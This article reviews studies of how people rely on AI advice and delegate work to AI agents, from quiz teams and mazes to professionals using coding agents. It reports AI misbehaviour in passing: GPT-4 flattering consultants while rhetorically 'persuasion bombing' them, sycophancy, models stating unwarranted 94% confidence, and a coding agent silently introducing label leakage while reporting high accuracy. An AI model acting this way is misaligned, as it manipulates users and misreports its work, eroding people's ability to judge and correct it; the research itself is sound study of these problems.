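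The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also made them less likely to check outside sources, so it seems to have replaced checking instead of prompting it. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The questions may have been too hard for people to make much use of a warning, and the researchers deliberately used ordinary uncertainty estimates, which are often overconfident about wrong answers. The results are therefore better evidence about current displays than about what a reliable warning could achieve.

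### Answering first or waiting

Other interfaces try to make people think before they accept an answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several such features, which they called cognitive forcing functions. One made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, and another made them wait for it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the functions reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but also on correct ones. People performed best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least, which makes it hard to persuade users to keep such features on when they can switch them off.

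The loss on correct suggestions can easily outweigh the gain from catching errors. In the earlier 100-case example, the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so each percentage point lost on its correct answers cancels four points gained in the catch rate. Suppose a delay raises the catch rate from 20% to 35% but lowers people's accuracy on the cases the AI gets right from 95% to 90%. Total accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. The delay may still be worthwhile where accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer, as it may in medicine.

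Newer tests have found much the same. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a review of this work, concludes that cognitive forcing and similar measures reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities in images. The experiment tested three interfaces. One gave advice that implied the answer without stating it, so people had to take the last step themselves. Another showed a permanent warning about relying on the AI, and the third highlighted uncertain words. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

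### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

An AI can also withhold an answer. If it abstains on the questions it would probably get wrong, people see fewer errors, but they may react differently to the advice they still receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, isolated that reaction by making the AI abstain at random.

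Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or allocating investments. Every question had two good options and several worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice, but never learned whether they had been right. The AI always gave one group advice, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two randomly chosen questions between the third and the sixth. The instructions had told this second group that the AI would give advice when it judged its input useful.

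On each of the last two questions, the AI recommended to every participant a good option that they hadn't chosen. The researchers counted the advice as accepted if the participant switched to that option.

Before the task, participants rated themselves on three items adapted from a financial skill questionnaire, and the average was their perceived expertise. The 115 people who scored at least 3.667 out of 5 counted as experts, though they weren't necessarily finance professionals.

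| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt expert | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

Abstention raised acceptance by 15 percentage points among people who felt they were experts. Among the others, acceptance fell by 5 points, though this drop was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The two changes almost exactly cancel across all participants, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that abstention made no difference.

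How participants responded to the AI's abstentions depended on how expert they believed they were. Their actual accuracy, measured by how often they chose a good option before seeing advice, didn't predict their response. A confident person who knows little may therefore respond in the same way as a real expert.

The abstaining AI seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of its advice more than it increased acceptance. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised. When it sometimes abstained, acceptance went from 61% to 67%, a change too small to be sure of. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort, because confident people have to reconcile every piece of advice with their own view. Self-rated experts reported less effort with the abstaining AI, at 2.1 on a five-point scale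 compared with 2.6. But the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points, and participants reported their effort after making all the decisions.

Another possible explanation is that some confident participants grew tired of unnecessary corrections. Where the abstaining AI gave no advice, the other AI recommended the alternative good option, even to people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement later accepted less advice, but the groups were small. The study shows that abstaining can work better than giving needless advice, but it is less clear that abstaining works better than staying quiet when the person is already right.

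The study also does not show how abstention affects overreliance, because the AI was never wrong. Self-rated experts who accepted more of its advice were correcting their underreliance. With a less accurate AI, accepting more advice could lead them to accept more errors, unless the AI abstained on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

### Challenging an answer

People who doubt an AI's answer often ask the AI to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Kellogg, Randazzo, Lifshitz and colleagues of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who did this while using GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 may be the ones who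 tried to check the answers.

When a consultant questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it typically responded with more statistics supporting that recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, praised the consultant's input and promised openness, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of logical arguments, claims about its credibility and appeals to partnership. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Walsh reports that they advise checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems as critics.

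Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. If there was no correct answer, GPT-4 wasn't necessarily wrong to defend its recommendation, and a consultant who accepted it wasn't necessarily overrelying. Counting rhetorical tactics also doesn't measure how often they changed anyone's mind. The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 responded to challenges than of how much harm those responses did.

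The opposite failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A sycophantic model may drop a correct answer as soon as someone doubts it. GPT-4 combined the two failures by flattering the consultants while refusing to change its conclusion.

Challenging a model's answers is a useful check only if the model withdraws wrong answers more readily than right ones. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 answers and the user questions every one. If it withdraws 4 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, 76 of the 84 it keeps are right, or about 90%. If it keeps all 100, or withdraws half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the answers it keeps are still only 80% right.

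### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules meant to avoid these failures. In Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, people can rely on Claude, but it matters whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may be happy for Claude to write it, unless they are trying to learn to program. Under the constitution, Claude should also convey exactly as much confidence as it has and be honest about what it did and didn't do. If Claude thinks a plan is mistaken, it should say so but respect the decision of the person it is working for.

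OpenAI's Model Spec is more specific about uncertainty. It ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Under the Spec, models should not flatter users, change the facts to suit a question's phrasing, or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. As in the constitution, they should raise concerns and then respect the user's decision.

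The constitution's test of reliance depends on candour, because people may endorse their reliance on a tool when they wrongly believe it is accurate, and that is still overreliance. The Model Spec's ranking is easier to test, but it treats "no answer" as equally good for everyone. Wolczynski and colleagues' results suggest that abstaining may help keep confident users engaged but not help other users, and may even put them off.

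In studies, models have often fallen short of these aims. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models rarely hedged and stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In another study it cites, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when users may most need to know them. The 94% figure comes from 2023, so it may not describe current models.

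An AI's candour matters most when people delegate work to it. Someone reading a doubtful answer can question it, but if an AI agent doesn't report that a file was missing, the person reading its report may have no reason to look for the gap. Even an expert who could easily have supplied the file or corrected the result may approve the work without knowing that anything went wrong.

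## Quiz teams and a shared maze: who decides who acts

To delegate well, someone has to know which partner is better at each part of a task. The economic idea of comparative advantage is that each partner should take the work they do best relative to the other, even if one is better at everything.

### Why the better partner need not do everything

Suppose a person and an AI have 100 questions to answer. Eighty are about published facts and 20 are about the person's own company.

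| | Published facts (80) | Own company (20) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Person alone | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| AI answers the facts, person the company questions | 72 | 16 | 88 |

The AI is much better overall, but the pair does best when the person answers only the 20 company questions. If the person also took 30 of the factual questions, so that each partner answered half, the pair would get only 79 right, fewer than the AI alone. A low rate of human involvement can therefore be the right one.

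Suppose a newer AI gets 17 of the company questions right, so that it does better than the person on both kinds of question. If it has time for all 100 questions, it should answer them all. If it has time for only 80, comparative advantage in the strict sense means it should still leave the company questions to the person, because that loses one correct answer, while leaving 20 factual questions would lose six.

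With AI agents, the person's time is usually the scarcer resource. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models someone who supervises several agents, each of which can search for missing information or ask the person for it. If an agent asks about something it could have found by searching, it may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer. An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, since it can do that work while it waits.

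As with advice, the most accurate AI isn't always the best one to delegate to (*Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, 2025). In the example, an AI that got 76 factual questions and two company questions right would score 78 alone, four fewer than the original AI. But if the person answered the company questions, the pair would score 92.

People often misjudge which tasks to hand over to an AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, had people and a more accurate AI classify images. Together they beat the AI alone when the AI passed images to people, but not when people passed images to the AI. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), people misjudged which images were hard and delegated the wrong ones.

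People may also prefer to stay involved even when they earn less by doing so. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment with 243 people, participants preferred an AI that advised them but earned the most when they had access to one that acted for them. They often changed or ignored the adviser's recommendations.

### Skilled quiz players with AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied delegation and advice-taking in the same people. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 games. Each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16, knowing them only by nicknames such as Magicarp. Entrants in an open competition had built these systems from older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

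Each game had two kinds of question. In a tossup, a moderator read clues that got steadily easier, and any player, human or AI, could buzz in with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one usually lost 5 and shut the whole team out of the question. The humans couldn't review an AI's answer before it buzzed, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the game, so leaving it unmuted was a form of delegation. In one game, the clues began with a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

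A team that won a tossup received a three-part bonus question, which tested how the humans used the AIs' advice. For each part, the humans agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

The teams made about 150 muting decisions. The best predictor of these decisions was the AI's recent accuracy, and teams muted up to 30% more on topics where the AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams and captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much.

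Judged against perfect foresight, 73% of decisions to mute an AI came too late. Gor and colleagues treat this as overreliance, but players had no reason to distrust an AI until they saw it make mistakes. Many of the late decisions were reasonable by the strategy-graded standard. Another 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average, which suggests some teams gave up on an AI after very little evidence.

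On the bonus questions, the teams did much better than either partner alone.

| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Humans' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AIs on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is stronger complementarity than most experiments find. The players were skilled and motivated, and they saw enough of the AIs to learn their habits. The partners also had different strengths, with the AIs ahead by more than 20 percentage points on 45% of the questions and the humans ahead by that much on 11%. But the question writers had targeted known weaknesses of people and AI, so people and AI may gain less from teaming up in ordinary work.

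In about half of the cases, the humans had no answer or weren't confident in one. They then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. When AI answers conflicted, the humans got better with practice at choosing between them, picking the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% in later rounds.

Agreement between the AIs influenced the teams most. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, but when the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams switched only 45% of the time. Players rarely chose an answer by its confidence score, and those who did were right barely more often than chance. Players tended to favour explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated the question's wording. Coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were better signs of a right answer.

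### How often the quiz teams relied too much or too little

Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time and failed to adopt a right answer from an AI 3.9% of the time. The figures in the conference version of the paper are slightly lower, at 1.5% and 3.7%.

The 1.7% figure understates overreliance because it covers all cases in which the team began with the right answer. In most of those, at least one AI agreed with the team, so the team had little reason to switch. In the 62 cases where neither AI agreed, teams gave up their right answer eight times (12.9%), still a low rate compared with most of the earlier experiments.

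Underreliance was concentrated in cases where one AI gave the right answer and the other repeated the team's mistake. Teams kept their wrong answer in 20 of these 31 cases (64.5%). These 20 cases make up about half of all the corrections that teams missed, and Gor and colleagues attribute them to confirmation bias.

However, the paper's counts suggest that sticking with the majority was a good policy. In at least 183 other cases, the team and one AI had the right answer and the other AI did not. When the team and one AI disagreed with the other AI, and one side was right, the majority was right about six times in seven, so many of the 20 errors were probably bad luck. The ratio is approximate because the counts add up to more than the 1,440 answers in the study.

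Strong teams tended to rely on the AIs too little and weak teams too much, while teams of medium skill came closest to the right amount. With only nine teams, this is suggestive at most.

### A maze where the AI chooses who moves

In the quiz, people decided when an AI could act. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave that decision to the AI. A language model and a person each controlled a marker in the same small maze, and the game ended when either marker reached the exit. They had ten turns, and only one marker could move per turn. The model saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own marker.

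On every turn, the model chose to move its own marker, give the person the turn with a recommended direction, or give the person the turn without one. The person could ignore a recommendation.

Li and colleagues varied who started closer to the exit. In one condition, the AI's route was five steps and the person's was seven. A second condition reversed these distances, and in a third, both routes were five steps. The prompt didn't state the distances, so the model had to work them out from the map. Four people each played ten mazes with each of four models in each condition, for a total of 480 episodes. The researchers also tested each model alone on 50 mazes.

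| Model | Mazes solved alone | Involved the person first: AI's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models nearly always moved their own marker unless the person had the shorter route. Command R, the weak model, involved the person more often when the routes were equal than when the person was closer. Averaged over the three conditions, Command R involved the person on 42.5% of first moves, compared with about 28% for each of the others. That average alone could make Command R seem the most collaborative of the four.

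The strong models still made some poor choices. When the person's route was shorter, Qwen moved its own marker first in seven of 40 episodes. Its teams averaged 5.18 turns when five were possible, a difference that matches one wasted turn in each of those seven episodes. Command R's teams finished 45% of mazes when the person was closer and only 17.5% when the AI was. Command R chose the right direction less than half the time, so a person who relied on its advice would often have gone the wrong way.

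### Using the person's move without giving up the choice

Across the 480 episodes, no model gave the person the first move without recommending a direction. Later in the games, handovers without a recommendation made up at most 3% of turns. The person could always overrule the recommendation, but the model chose who moved, suggested where to go and was the only one with access to the full maze. Involving a person in this way leaves most of the effective control with the AI.

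The maze also gave the models little reason to do anything else, because making a recommendation carried no penalty and a strong model's advice would nearly always be better than the person's guess. The result therefore doesn't show that models try to keep control. A fairer test would give the person part of the map that the model can't see, so that the person's independent view would be useful.

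Four of the paper's authors played the human part, knowing what the study was about. This could have affected the team results but not the first moves, which the model chose before the person had done anything. For the same reason, the 40 first moves in each condition amount to ten mazes repeated four times, so the evidence is weaker than the number of episodes suggests. The study also tested only four models, too few to establish that greater ability causes better choices about when to involve a person.

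A maze is a toy task in which the advantage is unusually easy to detect, because the model can count the steps. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents had to notice that they lacked information and decide whether to ask a person for it. They passed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. An agent that finds the shorter route in a maze may still fail to recognise when a person knows something it needs.

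### Knowing who knows what

A team's shared knowledge of who knows what is called its transactive memory. In a couple, one partner may keep track of the bills and the other of birthdays, and each needs to remember only whom to ask. To detect transactive memory, researchers usually check whether members know each other's specialities, trust each other's knowledge and coordinate their work. The quiz teams built some of this knowledge in a few hours, with one player advising a teammate to "trust System 1, not System 7, bro".

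In Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, 14 people who regularly used generative AI for work said they had learned which tasks it did well, such as rewording text whose content they had already checked. But the AI kept information about them only within a conversation. "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again," one said. They therefore had to explain their background repeatedly, and the AI couldn't adjust its answers to what they already knew. Some chatbots can now keep information about a user between conversations, which should reduce the repetition, but a record of a user's job doesn't by itself show when that user's judgement is better than the AI's.

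The interviewees thought the AI had expertise but checked what it told them, especially when the information was new to them. They were less careful about checking what colleagues told them, and one accepted a supervisor's word because he was "much, much smarter". Checking seems the better habit, though it reduces the time the AI saves.

They also said that they led the work and that the AI rarely took the initiative or offered a different opinion. A larger study of chatbot use fits this description. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used an automated classifier on 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI did the work with little or no human input in 18.2%. That second share was 58.7% for making presentation slides. The sample excluded agent products such as Claude Code,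 where the AI probably leads more often. As in the maze, these rates don't show whether people kept the parts of the work they did best.

Dividing the work may also affect how carefully people think about it. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, surveyed 891 students in the United States and Türkiye. Students who divided and coordinated work with the AI, or who substantially reworked its output, were more likely to say they had evaluated it critically. Familiarity with the AI made no difference beyond its link to these two habits. The evidence is weak because the correlations were below 0.2, the students judged their own critical thinking, and reworking an AI's output is close to the study's definition of thinking critically about it.

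Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) tested decisions directly with 81 teams in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the team could identify the best option only by combining it. Teams often fail at this because they spend their discussion on what everyone already knows. Teams with an AI that had all the information chose correctly more often than teams without AI, but teams whose AI had only part of it did no better. A fully informed AI largely removes the need to work out who knows what, but members with a partly informed AI still have to pool their knowledge and also judge how much information the AI has.

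## Professionals who use AI inside and outside their field

The quiz teams could learn what their AIs were good at because they soon found out which answers were right. A professional who gives an AI agent work from another field may never get that feedback, and may not know enough to judge the work without it. This kind of use is common. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved tasks from outside the person's occupation.

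Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same task and the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, five of each. They had 30 minutes to build a prototype that uses data on how employees spend their working time to predict who will leave. The company had used the same task to assess candidates for data science jobs, who had several days and no AI.

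The data have no column showing who left. The brief stated that this was missing and that dealing with the gap was part of the task. Participants had to create a substitute for the column before they could train a model.

### High accuracy that means nothing

A predictive model learns from examples with known answers, called labels. Label leakage occurs when the model's inputs reveal the label. Suppose an agent labels employees as leavers if they spend less than five hours a week in meetings, which gives 100 leavers among 1,000 employees. It then trains a model to predict these labels from data that include meeting hours. The model learns the five-hour rule and predicts all 1,000 labels correctly.

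Suppose that 100 employees actually left, but only ten of them were among the 100 that the rule marked. One employee in ten left overall, so the model's warnings are no better than names drawn at random. The model is right about 820 of the 1,000 employees, or 82%, while a model that always predicted "stays" would be right about 900. The 100% accuracy shows only that the model recovered the agent's rule. Nobody can calculate the 82% from the dataset, because it doesn't record who left.

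Participants could avoid this circularity by building the substitute label from columns the model doesn't use. The accuracy would still be for predicting the substitute, not real departures, so a sound notebook also needed to include a warning about this.

When the researchers pasted the brief into the agent, it introduced label leakage by default and reported accuracy of about 90% or more. Participants submitted 20 notebooks, of which 15 contained a trained model, and 11 of these had label leakage. None of the 11 participants noticed it.

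Ma and colleagues classified eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on their self-rated skill and experience in data science. Among those who trained a model, four of six experts and seven of nine novices had leakage in their work. This difference is too small to show that expertise helped prevent leakage. The only two participants who recognised the problem were data scientists.

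For the experts, accepting the accuracy figure was overreliance by either standard, because they had read the warning in the brief and knew enough to find near-perfect accuracy suspicious. A designer who had never trained a model is harder to blame. The designer could still have known that they could not judge the result. In ordinary work, that would be a reason not to delegate the task without a reviewer, but they did not have that choice in the study.

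### Finishing or understanding

Experts and novices tended to work differently. Experts more often explored the data, split the task into steps and corrected the agent's method along the way. Novices more often pasted in the brief and accepted what came back. The table shows the two extremes at the planning and review stages, with the average scores of the notebooks. (The participants it leaves out mostly asked the agent questions.)

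| What participants did | People | Experts among them | Notebook complete | Notebook valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: pasted in the brief | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Planning: explored the data and split the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |
| Review: looked over the surface | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
| Review: criticised the work in detail | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

After the task, the researchers tested whether participants understood their own notebooks, for example by asking what the substitute label consisted of and which inputs the model used. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Two novice designers completed every part of the task but scored zero on understanding. An expert data scientist understood everything he had done but had completed only an eighth of the notebook. The seven participants with the best understanding had completed an average of 30% of their notebooks, compared with 76%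 for the other eleven whom the researchers could score.

Expertise didn't guarantee understanding. Three of the eight experts scored zero, and they had left most of the work to the agent. One of them, a senior data scientist, gave the task to three subagents, didn't look at their intermediate work and ran out of time before he could review the result. How much people delegated predicted their understanding better than their expertise did. People who kept more control understood the work better but finished less of it.

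The 30-minute limit probably made this tradeoff look harsher than it would be in a normal job, where someone could let the agent finish and then spend a day studying the result. The scoring may exaggerate it too, since the researchers left out questions about steps a participant hadn't reached, and one chart is easier to explain than a whole pipeline. The validity scores have a similar problem, because a notebook without a trained model can't lose marks for leakage.

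Novices who couldn't review the work themselves sometimes asked the agent to do it. One designer pasted in the list of required outputs and asked whether the prototype included them all. An engineer had several agents criticise each other. Both notebooks were complete but had label leakage. Another designer read nearly everything the agent produced, but said she could not "really pick out issues" and would keep reading.

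Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI help. Most caught errors that were obvious from the text, and 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly left out employees who didn't use Copilot. But nobody noticed that its conclusion discussed a negative correlation when the output showed correlations of about zero. Checking a claim against its evidence seems to be hard for experts too, so missed errors in AI-assisted work may be due as much to the difficulty of checking as to deference to the AI.

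Participants who had been more willing to delegate data science to AI were more confident in their output, more engaged and more satisfied afterwards, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid than anyone else's. When asked to rate their own involvement on a five-point scale, novices overestimated it by about one point on average, while experts' ratings were about right. But the question asked about their usual work, and some may have behaved differently on an unfamiliar task.

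These findings all come from 20 people at one company who did one task, and Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses. Expertise and trust are also hard to separate in this group, because the experts tended to trust AI more and only one of them distrusted it.

### The expertise paradox

*Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (Hayati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem among 15 researchers whose projects crossed into a second field. One was an explainable machine learning researcher working on virology, and another was a historian drawing on memory studies. For one to two weeks, they used ChatGPT in their projects, along with its Deep Research mode, which searches many sources and writes a cited report. Twelve of the 15 rated their confidence in their main field at 8 or higher, but only four did so for their second field.

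In a study of researchers who work in two fields, participants relied on AI mostly in their second field, where it quickly gave them unfamiliar terms and background. In their main field, they were more critical of its answers and mostly looked for new ideas without it. Hayati and colleagues call this the expertise paradox, because people get the most from AI where they are least able to check it.

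An example shows why both halves can be true. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in each of a researcher's two fields, and she accepts all of its correct answers. In her main field, she knows 85 of the answers and catches 15 of the AI's 20 errors. In her second field, she knows 30 of the answers and catches two of the errors.

| | Right without AI | Right with AI | Gain | AI errors accepted |
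|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main field | 85 | 95 | 10 | 5 |
| Second field | 30 | 82 | 52 | 18 |

The AI helps her five times as much in the second field, but it also leaves her with more than three times as many of its errors. It still makes sense to use it there if she would otherwise be guessing. She is overrelying on it when she treats her score of 82 in that field as if it were the 95 she gets in her own, for example by publishing a claim about virology that no virologist has read.

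The study supports the paradox as a description of how researchers see AI. It doesn't measure how many errors they accepted, because participants judged for themselves whether each session had succeeded. A researcher who finds fewer faults in a second field may be getting better answers there or missing more mistakes.

### When AI supplies the missing expertise

The strongest evidence that AI can make up for missing expertise comes from a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 of the company's professionals to work for a day on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

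Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it. Among people working alone without AI, technical staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed much the same mix.

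Dell'Acqua and colleagues also looked at employees who rarely develop new products. Those who worked alone with AI did as well as pairs without AI that included someone who regularly did such work. The researchers conclude that AI can stand in for an experienced colleague. But among employees in the same study who worked alone without AI, those who rarely developed products scored almost exactly as well as those who did so regularly, so it is unclear how much expertise the less experienced employees lacked.

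AI users were worse at choosing among their ideas. Everyone wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The AI users still produced better proposals because their initial ideas were better. Many of them kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in the final text, which may mean that they accepted its work too readily or that they had prompted it well. They weren't overconfident, and were about nine percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect a place in the top 10%.

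This result is compatible with the expertise paradox because an early product idea needs little checking. It has no single right answer, a weak part does limited harm, and the company will test it before selling anything. In Ma and colleagues' task, by contrast, one hidden mistake made the whole result worthless.

An earlier experiment included both kinds of task. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and a partly different team studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who worked with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the results. On a product innovation task that GPT-4 could do well, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants in the lower half on an initial test improved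 by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the upper half.

The researchers also gave consultants a brand strategy case they had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. The model handled the spreadsheet correctly but missed a crucial point in the interview notes.

| | Correct on the brand case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompts | 60.0% |

At least 16% of the consultants who would have been right alone were wrong with GPT-4, and at least 29% were wrong when they also received the introduction. The consultants were working in their own field and had the interview notes in front of them, so lack of expertise doesn't explain these errors. The researchers call the boundary between what AI can and can't do a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it. The results show what happens when professionals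 cross this boundary without noticing, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would fail. Newer models may well pass it.

People without expertise can also fail to benefit fully from a good AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices who worked with language models often scored below the models alone, so many would have done better by copying a model's answer.

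### Programmers and the agents they supervise

Evidence from programmers using AI inside their own field has changed quickly. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, has updated a trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The trial randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

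In the later trial, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for developers from the original group and 4% for new recruits. The uncertainty range for both estimates includes a slowdown of up to 9%. METR nevertheless thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, because some of them withheld from the trial the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

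The trials measured speed, not whether developers accepted faulty code. They are still relevant to delegation because people who misjudge how much AI helps them are likely to give it the wrong tasks. The 2025 trial shows that even experts working on familiar code can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

Faster agents also leave developers more code to check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Nobody can read that much code closely every week, so developers increasingly approve plans and run tests instead. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about no longer understanding the code. Even so, 11 of the 21 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones.

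*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people supervise a coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with the agent. On two tasks, the agent wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

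The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so practice at delegating doesn't seem to replace knowledge of the code.

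Most participants checked the agent's work, but in ways that couldn't reveal the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't expose this. Testing a $50 charge with a $50 refund would, because the total should be zero and the faulty code gives $50. The table shows how far participants got.

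| Outcome | Hidden defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Expertise matters in supervision partly because a person has to guess what might be wrong before they can test for it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that asking the agent to "check" its code often left that guess to the agent. Participants had been told that the checks were incomplete, so those who relied on them alone were overrelying by either standard. But some had a reasonable excuse, such as one who said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that he would check more carefully if they mattered.

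After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Feedback may have caused the improvement, as it did in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but participants also had more practice by then, and some suspected a trap. The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. People fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. This evidence is weak because those 11 cases come from six people and the defects varied greatly in difficulty.

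### Skills that people lose or never learn

If expertise lets people catch an agent's mistakes, it matters whether they can still acquire that expertise while using an agent. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise an agent.

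In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens once the help ends. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their code and added new features with only the chatbot.

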